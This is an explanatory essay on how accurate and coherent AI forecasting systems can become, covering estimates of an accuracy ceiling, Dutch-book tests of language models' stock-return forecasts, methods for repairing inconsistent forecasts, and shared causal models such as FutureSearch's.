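Prediction markets have grown enormously since 2010, so a repeat of the study would be informative. Alexander asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repeat it with recent sports bets, and the agent reported almost exactly the same results. That would favour Reeves, but Alexander could not follow the agent's reasoning and doesn't vouch for it.

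### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling on accuracy. He uses a skill scale from Metaculus on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scores zero, as *AI forecasting in 2026* explains. He gives approximate scores of −20 for answering 50% to everything, 35 for professional forecasters, between 40 and 50 for Samotsvety (a team of unusually successful forecasters), and 100 for a perfect forecaster.

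He gets three possible ceilings, or "anchors", by assuming that the best AI will surpass the best people by as much as some earlier advance:

- **Statistical models to markets.** If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study, it reaches 56.
- **Professionals to Samotsvety.** Samotsvety's own published record suggests a score of 50, which is 15 points above the professionals. Another 15 points gives 65.
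- **Human to computer chess.** When computers first beat the world champion in 1997, starting the game one pawn down was enough to cost them their lead. They can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three, which he equates to three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then takes three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, and arrives at about 85.

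The result based on Samotsvety depends heavily on how good that team is. Alexander calls its published record "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer of his draft thought a score of 40 was more realistic than 50. With a score of 40, Samotsvety is only 5 points ahead of the professionals, and the same method gives a ceiling of 45 instead of 65. The chess result, which adds three times that lead to Samotsvety's score, falls from 95 to 55.

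A deeper problem with the chess comparison is that both chess players can see the whole board, so everything that separates a grandmaster from perfect play is a failure of reasoning, or learning error in the terms used for forecasts. A forecaster's error can also come from missing information, and the three pawns in the chess comparison can't be used to estimate how much of it does. Some of Alexander's draft readers raised a different objection, that a computer can practise chess against itself millions of times but can't do this with world events. He replied, fairly, that this affects how hard a superhuman forecaster is to build, but not how far people are from the best possible play.

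Alexander next considers a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and estimates the probability that each AI would give on average. His answers are 54%, 56% and 62%. These sound like timid adjustments, but the AI doesn't know which events will happen, and the average includes cases in which it moved the wrong way. Suppose that a calibrated AI says 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half. Among the events that happen, 64% had the higher forecast and 36% the lower one, so the average forecast for them is

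0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

The same calculation for each anchor gives the following, where the last two columns are worked out from Alexander's averages.

| Anchor | Skill score | Average forecast if the event happens | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models to markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
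| Chess | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

Someone deciding whether to insure a shipment or open a factory would benefit from a forecast that moved from 50% to 64% or 36%. But even the highest anchor leaves three-quarters of the market's error on these questions.

Alexander's conversion between the scales is also rough. An AI that scores 85 is 15 points short of perfect, yet it gives events that happen an average probability of only 62%. This may be partly because questions on which the market stands at 50% are harder than most. The skill scale also uses a logarithmic transformation, so equal steps don't represent equal progress, and Alexander admits that his "napkin-math" relied increasingly on AI. The three scores are best read as illustrations of a moderate gain, and are weak evidence about where the ceiling is.

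### Are the best people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the firmer prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

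They argue that the main limitation of human thinking is speed. Machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards long calculations at high speed, which few real tasks do. In forecasting, they expect a high irreducible error, with human performance already "essentially near that limit", but they give no measurement of the limit. They also leave open what counts as a meaningful lead and how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so an AI that won only through better calibration might not refute them.

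A group that includes Alexander replied later that year in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepted that irreducible error exists but saw "no reason to place this at the human level", since evolution didn't select people for good Brier scores. An observer in 1980 might have put the limit on accuracy at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters who did better, and teams with better ways of combining forecasts did better still.

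This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the limit is exactly at the current record. It is weaker evidence that a large gain remains, because people also keep breaking records, by smaller and smaller margins, as performance approaches a real limit. The group conceded that the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much" and that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen their example well.

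Their prediction has held so far, because AI has matched professional teams but not clearly beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on a different argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by a lack of capability. That could be true even if AI became far better than people at forecasting.

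Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch takes nearly the opposite view of human skill. He told The Transcript Desk that reality contains a lot of detail "far beyond the human mind to understand", and that more intelligent systems will find patterns in it. For example, he says an AI might discover a hidden structure in international politics by training on forecasting questions. It might be unable to explain the structure, but could perhaps write a program that used it to predict accurately.

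Schwarz says human superforecasters mostly disagree with him and think their methods are close to optimal. Their opinion is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can't notice patterns that are beyond them. But Schwarz could use the same reasoning to explain away any lack of evidence for his claim. He admits he can't prove it, and he also sells AI forecasts.

The clearest cases for his view would be subjects where the facts that decide the outcome already exist but are hard to interpret. Schwarz suggests drug trials. Much of what determines whether a drug works is already present in its chemistry and in the human body, so an AI might predict results in a way that biologists have overlooked. An election depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as a scandal in the final week, which a better reading of today's data may not help predict.

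### What a plateau would mean

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander had already proposed AI forecasting as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider outlook. If AI levels off near the accuracy of the best human forecasters, he wrote, they may also be right that it won't greatly surpass people at persuasion or research. If it keeps improving, the same may happen with other skills. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

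Reeves thinks this is the wrong test. He compares it to judging AI by whether it can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" at most things, but not at forecasting. If AI forecasters plateau because of irreducible error, he is right that the plateau would be little evidence about AI in other fields.

But a plateau could easily have another cause. AI systems might copy market prices, which would keep them about as accurate as the market. They might have learned human forecasters' habits, including bad ones, from human writing. Or they might all be reading the same public documents, in which case new data would raise the limit on their accuracy. The plateau also might not be at the human level, since ForecastBench still bases that level on forecasts made in 2024, as Good Judgment complains.

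Agreement between forecasters is just as ambiguous. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts may be close to the best possible, or the forecasters may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. They could withhold market prices, give an AI more time to reason about the same documents, or give it new documents but the same reasoning time. If new documents still improved its forecasts after extra reasoning had stopped helping, missing data would be the more likely cause. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if very different systems all stalled at the same score and combining their forecasts didn't improve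 it. Even then, a better reasoner might find something they had all missed.

Evidence that accuracy can still improve can be more direct, because one forecaster that reliably does better proves it. Alur and colleagues have already shown this on a small scale, since combining their system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. If an AI repeatedly beat a new team of professionals by a large margin, with the same information and no market prices to copy, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Schwarz would also expect some of the winning forecasts to look wrong to experts until the outcomes were known.

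A small win would be less conclusive, because an AI that levelled off at Alexander's lowest anchor would also fit Reeves's description of "slightly superhuman". A small win would also be hard to detect. On questions where people say 50% and a calibrated AI says 64% or 36%, a test would need about 370 independent questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically clear difference, and Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between bots and professionals had 99.

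## Stock returns over several days: do linked forecasts fit together?

Forecasting tournaments score each answer separately, so a forecaster can do well while giving answers that contradict each other. Contradictions matter more when someone forecasts several steps ahead, because each step relies on the forecasts before it. Stock prices are convenient for finding contradictions because researchers can list every possible outcome, ask about one day or several, and work out exactly how the answers should relate.

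### How probabilities multiply along a chain

The probability of a whole forecast chain follows from the chain rule. For three events A, B and C,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after P(A) is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of an event given that the earlier ones happened. The rule holds however strongly the events depend on one another. Suppose two stocks each have a 50% chance of rising tomorrow, and the second rises 80% of the time when the first does. The chance that both rise is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Multiplying the two 50% forecasts would give 25%.

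If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain has a 35% chance of coming true. At 95% per step, the chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 95% for each step when the truth is 90% is therefore off by 5 percentage points per step but by 25 points for the chain. The error adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score for a single step, which would be hard to detect in a tournament, but adds 0.0625 for the chain, 25 times as much.

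Errors in both directions do much less harm. If the forecaster says 95% for five of the steps and 85% for the other five, the probability for the whole chain comes out at 34%, almost exactly right. Long chains are most vulnerable to a steady bias, such as always being a little too confident that the next step will happen.

### One story or many branches

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, since the combination can't happen unless each event in it happens. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for it among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian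 invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

The invasion makes the suspension easier to believe because it gives a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the higher conditional probability then raises their estimate for both. In terms of the chain rule, people don't reduce the conditional probability enough to account for the small chance of an invasion. A planner can make the same mistake by adding plausible details to a scenario, which make it more convincing but less likely.

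Language models now rarely make this mistake in its simplest form. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the rule on 0% to 10% of 50 English test items. But the classic examples are famous, so a model may have learned the answers without learning to apply the rule elsewhere. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), researchers asked an AI model called Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right all 500 times on the original version of the problem and wrong all 500 times on an edited version.

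A careful forecaster gives a probability to every branch rather than relying on one story. In the first two steps of the British chain, growth either exceeds 0.6% or doesn't, and the Bank of England then holds or cuts interest rates. In this invented example, the Bank has an 80% chance of holding rates if growth exceeds 0.6% and a 40% chance if it doesn't.

| | Bank holds | Bank cuts |
|---|---|---|
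| Growth above 0.6% (35%) | 28% | 7% |
| Growth of 0.6% or less (65%) | 26% | 39% |
| Total | 54% | 46% |

The most likely path, at 39%, is weaker growth followed by a cut. Overall, though, the Bank is more likely to hold than to cut, because the paths that end in a hold, one for each growth figure, have a higher combined probability. In a chain of many steps, even the most likely path may have a tiny probability, but adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same outcome can still give a useful forecast. These totals make sense only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another under the rules of probability.

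### Betting against a language model

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turned this theorem into a test.

They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary). The model then had to forecast the next day's return on the same scale. The researchers divided the possible returns into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. In one particularly bad case, the model gave these answers:

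| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. A trader could treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the return falls in that range. The trader buys a contract on each narrow range, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sells one on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow contracts pays the trader $1, which covers the $1 owed on the wide contract. If the return falls outside that range, no contract pays anything. Either way the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each of the three contracts.

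Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit per unit staked that a hypothetical trader could guarantee by using the forecasts as prices. Suppose the forecasts are adjusted until they are coherent, with the largest single adjustment kept as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this largest adjustment equals the arbitrage profit. In the example, adding 1.11 percentage points to each narrow range and subtracting 1.11 points from the wide one removes the contradiction. Since the true probabilities must be coherent, we can tell before knowing what the stock did that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong by 1.11 points or more.

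The experiment covered two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". Fifteen models forecast the next day's return. The four bins can be combined into 14 events, such as "not below −1", and each model answered each question in a fresh session, so it couldn't see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar then used one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for harder versions of the task that covered up to four days. With four bins a day, four days have 4⁴ = 256 possible paths.

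On the one-day questions, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Mistral result means that the worst of the model's 14 forecasts on a typical stock-day was wrong by at least about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B was also more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both ran at their providers' default reasoning settings.

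Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, probably in part because the next day's return is so hard to predict that there was little accuracy to gain. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored each stock's history and gave the standard bell-curve probabilities every time would score about 0.205, near the middle of the range. A model's forecasts could still be very inconsistent with each other.

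The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of them may have seen the outcomes in their training data. Incoherence proves that a forecaster has some learning error, but a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

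### Links across stocks and days

The forecasts were less consistent with one another when the questions linked two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about 16 joint events, such as stock A falling sharply on the same day that stock B rises sharply. Adding these to the questions about each stock raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the model's score in the one-stock test.

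Some increase was to be expected, because a trader with more contracts to choose from can never do worse. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were connected. In the "linked" sets, some of the questions split a single event into all its parts. For example, the chance that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the chances that it falls sharply while stock B lands in each of its four bins. The "dispersed" sets had just as many joint events but never all the parts of one event, so the forecasts did not have to satisfy any such sum. Arbitrage profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

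The two-day result is the closest this experiment comes to a forecast chain, and it suggests that models have trouble making the steps agree. It doesn't show whether the trouble grows with each added day, because the prompts for longer horizons opened with different instructions, which changed the model's answers even to identical questions about the next day.

Coherence can also be tested on forecasts that nobody can score for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are about four times the next-day figure, but the contradictions were no worse at ten years than at two.

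### Why more context can do harm

Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts much less coherent, even though more relevant information should help a forecaster. Revealing the company's name also made them somewhat less coherent. The headlines may still have improved accuracy, which arbitrage profit doesn't measure. But anyone forecasting a chain of real events has to use the news, so the result is a bad sign for forecasts made one question at a time.

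Remarks unrelated to the stock also raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One of the worst was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", probably because a suggested figure pulls every answer the same way. If it raises both the estimated chance that a stock will rise and the estimated chance that it won't, the two no longer add up to 100%. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% made the forecasts less coherent.

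Asking the same question again didn't help much, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, so the model could evidently make its forecasts agree when it made them together. This is practical for 14 events, but ten days with four bins each have more than a million possible paths, which is too many to ask about in one prompt.

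### Joint forecasts by older and newer models

The ForecastBench questions about pairs of events were an early test of joint forecasts against real outcomes. They made up half of the 1,000 questions for AI systems in the first round, in 2024. The superforecasters answered only questions about single events, so Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' joint forecasts by multiplying their forecasts for each event, as if the events were independent.

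On single questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best AI scored 0.122. With the joined questions included, the scores were 0.076 and 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled. Multiplying the human forecasts to answer the joined questions probably understated the humans' ability, since it ignored any connection between the events. The AI systems could have taken such connections into account but still did worse.

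Those models are more than two years old, and no similar comparison exists for the current leaders. When the Forecasting Research Institute described the benchmark in October 2025, each round had 500 single questions and apparently no combined ones. The evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters is therefore about separate events.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on whether their forecasts add up across branches, as in the interest rate table. The problems were invented, so the right answers were known exactly. In one, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close, and the reader has to judge from the paper's record whether it is careful or careless. The chance that it is careful is 25.8%. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

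0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't make the models' answers more coherent.

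Within each model, answers with large gaps had errors two to five times as large as answers with small gaps, by a measure based on the odds. Breaking a question into steps can therefore expose a mistake, but it may not show which number is wrong. The answer built up from the branches was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model.

### Repairing forecasts that disagree

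*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an election. An AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second forecast should be no higher than the first. The smallest correction sets both to 45%.

If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for a win by 1% was already right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared error for the pair still falls, as it always does when forecasts are moved by the smallest amount needed to satisfy a rule that the true chances satisfy. But someone who only wanted the forecast for the 1% win is worse off, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to trust.

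Yuan and colleagues look for the answer in the reasoning behind the forecasts. One forecast might rest on opinion polls and the other on the state of the economy, and a reader who sees both arguments can judge which is stronger or combine them. Their system works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes several questions related to the original. They include its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next.
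2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and reasons together and revises each probability. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts.

The researchers tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%. They also tried simpler methods and versions of their own system with one part removed. The last column of this table covers forecasts that should have added up to 100%.

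| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full system without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Full system without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Average of ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that obeys the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% |

Reading the reasons accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Without the reasons, the system made the forecasts almost as consistent but improved the Brier score by less than a third as much. Consistency seems to have contributed little, since the version not trained for it was just as accurate. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when told to, but its forecasts got worse.

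The system's advantage in accuracy over an average of ten forecasts was also small enough to be due to chance. Its clearest achievement is making forecasts agree without losing accuracy, which matters to someone who has to base a plan on several of them.

Training a forecaster for accuracy may also make its forecasts somewhat more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for accuracy and found that its forecasts also left fewer opportunities for arbitrage.

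### The gap between four days and a long chain

Even the four-day stock experiment is much simpler than a detailed forecast of politics or technology. Andrews and Sarkar chose the bins in advance, so the model didn't have to list the possible outcomes itself. In a political chain, a forecaster might divide 100% among five outcomes and miss a sixth, the one that happens, and the forecasts would still pass every test of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar also compared accuracy only on next-day events, so the experiment doesn't show how well any model estimates the chance of a particular four-day path.

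Yuan and colleagues worked with groups of about seven questions, whose logical relationships were given to the system in advance. They note that cost and running time kept them from reconciling large numbers of forecasts. Most links in a long chain are also looser than the relationships in those groups. A recession makes an election defeat more likely but doesn't imply it, so logic alone can't determine the right conditional probability. An alternative is to derive all the forecasts from one model of their shared causes.

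Learning those conditional probabilities from outcomes is slow, because a forecast of the tenth step can be scored only if the first nine steps happen. All nine happen 39% of the time if each has a 90% chance, but only about once in 500 attempts if each has a 50% chance.

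## One model behind thousands of forecasts: how an AI combines many factors

Related forecasts are easier to keep consistent if they all come from a single causal model. To build such a model, a forecaster has to turn many separate facts into a probability and track which events share a cause, so that news about one event changes the forecasts for the others.

### Weighing evidence

The usual method is to start from a base rate and adjust it for each new fact. The size of the adjustment depends on the fact's likelihood ratio, which is how often the fact appears when the event is going to happen, divided by how often it appears when it isn't. The calculation is simplest in odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives

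new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a company's chief executive will leave within six months, and 10% of chief executives do. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Fact | Frequency if the executive will leave | Frequency if not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
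| Chair refuses to back the executive in public | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Executive sells a large block of shares | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Board extends the executive's contract | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |

A fact can be common before departures and still not help predict them. If 90% of departing executives gave a press interview in their last months, but so did 90% of those who stayed, the ratio is 1 and an interview doesn't change the odds.

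Now suppose a second newspaper copies the first one's story about the chair's refusal. A forecaster who multiplies by 4 a second time goes from 31% to 64% without having learned anything. To avoid this, the forecaster has to calculate each ratio taking the earlier facts as given. After the first report, a copy is about equally likely to appear whether the executive leaves or stays, so its ratio is about 1. Many facts overlap only partly and are harder to handle. For example, the executive may have sold shares because of the chair's refusal, in which case the sale should have a ratio closer to 1 than to 1.5.

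### Can a language model supply the ratios?

A computer can do the multiplication perfectly, but it needs sensible ratios. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether a language model can provide them. The agent searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it updates a short "belief state", which contains a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The model revises the probability by judgment, without a formula.

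For comparison, Murphy took the search results for 80 questions and asked a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event was going to happen and how typical they would be if it wasn't. A program turned each pair of ratings into a likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule.

Judgment was clearly more accurate than the formula. Its Brier score was about 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best version of the formula and 0.136 for the starting forecasts, which used no evidence. The formula improved on the starting forecasts by only about 40% as much as judgment did.

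Even that result required heavily discounting the evidence, because multiplying the full ratios counts overlapping facts more than once. In the best version, a ratio of 4 counted as about 1.6. In one of the weaker versions, the best discount gave the evidence no weight. Murphy chose the discounts using the same 80 questions, which favoured the formula, but it still lost. Bayes' rule is correct, so the problem is probably the model's ratios.

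Writing down the belief state helped two of the three models Murphy tried. It raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4.

These judgments can be unsteady, as they were on the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and fell to 5% after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when it found President Trump's order and saw that Google Maps had changed its label. It finished at 28% because WorldAtlas used fixed map images that somebody would have to redraw. The name did not appear in time. The model missed the point about the images in the other four runs, and the average of all five was 57%, so averaging lost most of the benefit of the most useful fact it had found.

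A different approach is to remove the overlap before combining the evidence. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, a program extracts claims about causes from documents and joins them into chains that lead to the event. If two chains point the same way and share too many links, the program keeps only the stronger one. It then calculates the chance that at least one of the remaining chains operates. For two chains of strength a and b, this is

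1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two independent chains of strength 0.5 give 0.75. If they are really the same chain described twice, the answer should be 0.5.

On four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 had an average Brier score of 0.179 with this method and 0.244 when it answered directly. The best alternative method scored 0.212. Without the step that filters and combines the chains, this method's score rose to 0.192.

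These gains are large, but Liu and colleagues used old models with a lot of room to improve. GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, scored 0.269, which is worse than always saying 50%. Adding a basic document retrieval system worsened its score to 0.300, so more evidence can make forecasts less accurate when a model weighs it poorly.

### Grids and networks built by hand

People tried to connect large numbers of forecasts long before language models existed. FutureSearch tells some of this history in *The shared world model behind every forecast*. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, at the American research organisation RAND, developed the cross-impact matrix, a grid in which each cell shows how one event would change the probability of another. The CIA adopted the method within a few years.

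Experts filled in these grids by hand. Ten events need 90 cells, because each event can affect nine others, and a thousand events need 999,000. Even a complete grid covers only pairs, so it can't show that an oil shortage and a bank failure might together cause a recession that neither would cause alone. An expert would have to consider 1,024 cases to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no factors.

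Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, make this more manageable. An expert draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. A full table for ten events needs 1,023 separate probabilities, but a network needs at most 35 if no event has more than two direct causes. When news arrives about one event, a program can update all the events connected to it. A network can also prevent double counting, since two newspaper reports with arrows from the same source don't count as independent evidence.

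The saving depends on drawing the right arrows. If the expert leaves out a real connection, the network treats the two events as unrelated, however carefully the expert estimated the numbers.

According to FutureSearch, both methods ran short of expert time because somebody has to keep revising the connections as the world quickly changes. More recent projects have also needed a lot of human work. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", simplified Bayesian networks that experts made to find informative questions about AI risk. Metaculus has built a tool for drawing causal graphs. In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Dan Schwarz, Metaculus's former chief technology officer, called connecting all its forecasts in this way "the holy grail", but said that nobody has yet made a really good version.

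A program can also learn a network from past data, but it needs many examples of each combination of factors. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that made superforecasters famous. Its networks used up to four factors to predict whether events would happen, including a person's forecast, its distance from the group's consensus and the person's past accuracy.

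The networks did worse than the consensus alone, a weighted average of the forecasts that Martin had adjusted to be more confident. Each method's score was the chance that it gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it didn't. The consensus scored 98.5% and the best network about 94%. Adding the forecaster's record and the time left didn't help, partly because the consensus already reflected much of the same information.

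The networks also had to sort each factor into a few bands to keep the tables small. The version with all four factors used four bands for the forecast itself and had only 48 combinations in total. Finer bands would have preserved more information but left fewer examples of each combination.

### FutureSearch's shared model

Language models can do much of the work that experts had no time for. In 2026 FutureSearch began checking new forecasts against a shared model built from thousands of others. The system looks for causes that several questions share, which the company calls "drivers", without anyone specifying the connections in advance. It revises these drivers as the world changes. For example, forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and of its stock market listing may both depend on assumptions about the company, and those assumptions should be the same in both forecasts.

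The process, which FutureSearch describes in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, works roughly like this:

1. AI agents research and forecast each question separately.
2. A reviewing model groups related questions into themes and forms one "house view" of each theme.
3. It compares the forecasts with the house view and revises the ones that don't fit.

The review can find forecasts that obey the rules of probability but are still implausible. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, because the narrower event has the lower probability. But they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 88% chance that Austria will be among its targets, which is absurd. A sensible correction raises the 8% a little and lowers the 7% a lot.

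FutureSearch tested the review by pastcasting, and each revision could draw only on questions with the same or earlier forecast dates. The Brier score improved for all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically clear. Most questions had no related ones to compare with, so their forecasts did not change. The forecasts that did change improved by about 0.0048 on average.

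These gains are small. For an event that happens, improving the score by 0.003 is like raising a forecast from 70% to 70.5%, and improving it by 0.0048 is like raising the forecast to 70.8%. The leading system on FutureSearch's own leaderboard scores 0.112 on yes-or-no questions, so a gain of 0.003 would remove less than 3% of its remaining error. That gain is still about the gap between second and fourth place on the leaderboard. The review costs a few dollars for a test that requires a few thousand dollars of research.

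All these figures come from the company, which tested its own product on its own benchmark. They are plausible, because the agents with the least consistent forecasts tended to gain the most, as we would expect if the review corrects real mistakes. However, they show only that a shared model slightly improves forecasts that were already good, not that it can predict a long series of events.

FutureSearch also found that agents whose forecasts needed less correction tended to be more accurate. The review moved forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question for the most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 5, and by 2.04 points for the least accurate, which used Claude Sonnet 5. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

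The company suggests using this measure for forecasts decades ahead, since it doesn't require known outcomes. It accepts that forecasts can be consistent but wrong, but argues that this "takes effort", because each forecast has to look reasonable while all of them err in the same direction. Its chief executive had already produced a set of forecasts that seems to fit this description.

### Thirty-three forecasts and one shared assumption

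In 2026 a US export control forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable. Schwarz wanted to predict how access would return, partly because people were betting on it. He spent 12 to 16 hours building a model of the situation from 33 smaller forecasts. These forecasts covered several possible reasons for the ban, such as a misunderstanding, an attempt to gain political leverage, or a real fear of foreign threats or hacking.

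Nearly every forecast, in every scenario, assumed that Americans would get access first and foreigners later. In fact, access returned for everyone at once.

Considering several reasons for the ban could not correct this. If Schwarz had given "Americans first" a 90% chance under each reason, the overall forecast would have been 90% however he divided the probability among them. Adding more reasons would have made the model look more thorough without changing its forecast.

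The same problem affects any large set of forecasts. If 33 forecasts each have an independent 20% chance of being badly wrong, about seven will be, and the rest can still support a useful plan. If all 33 depend on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, they will usually all be sound, but one time in five they will all fail together. Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve this, because it can't remove an error they all share.

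Checking for consistency would probably not have helped Schwarz, because his forecasts agreed with one another. A shared model could make such a mistake worse. If one agent had predicted that everyone would regain access together, a reviewer might have revised that forecast to fit the others. FutureSearch's results suggest that its revisions help more often than they hurt, but that is an average over many questions. In its user guide, *World Modeling*, the company recommends turning off the shared model when running the same question several times, because earlier answers influence later ones.

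A better safeguard is to forecast the shared assumption as a separate question. Schwarz could have asked who would regain access first, with "everyone at once" as one possible answer, and then made the other forecasts separately for each answer. This works only if somebody notices the assumption. People or AI systems with different information and habits of reasoning are more likely to notice it than another run of the same system.

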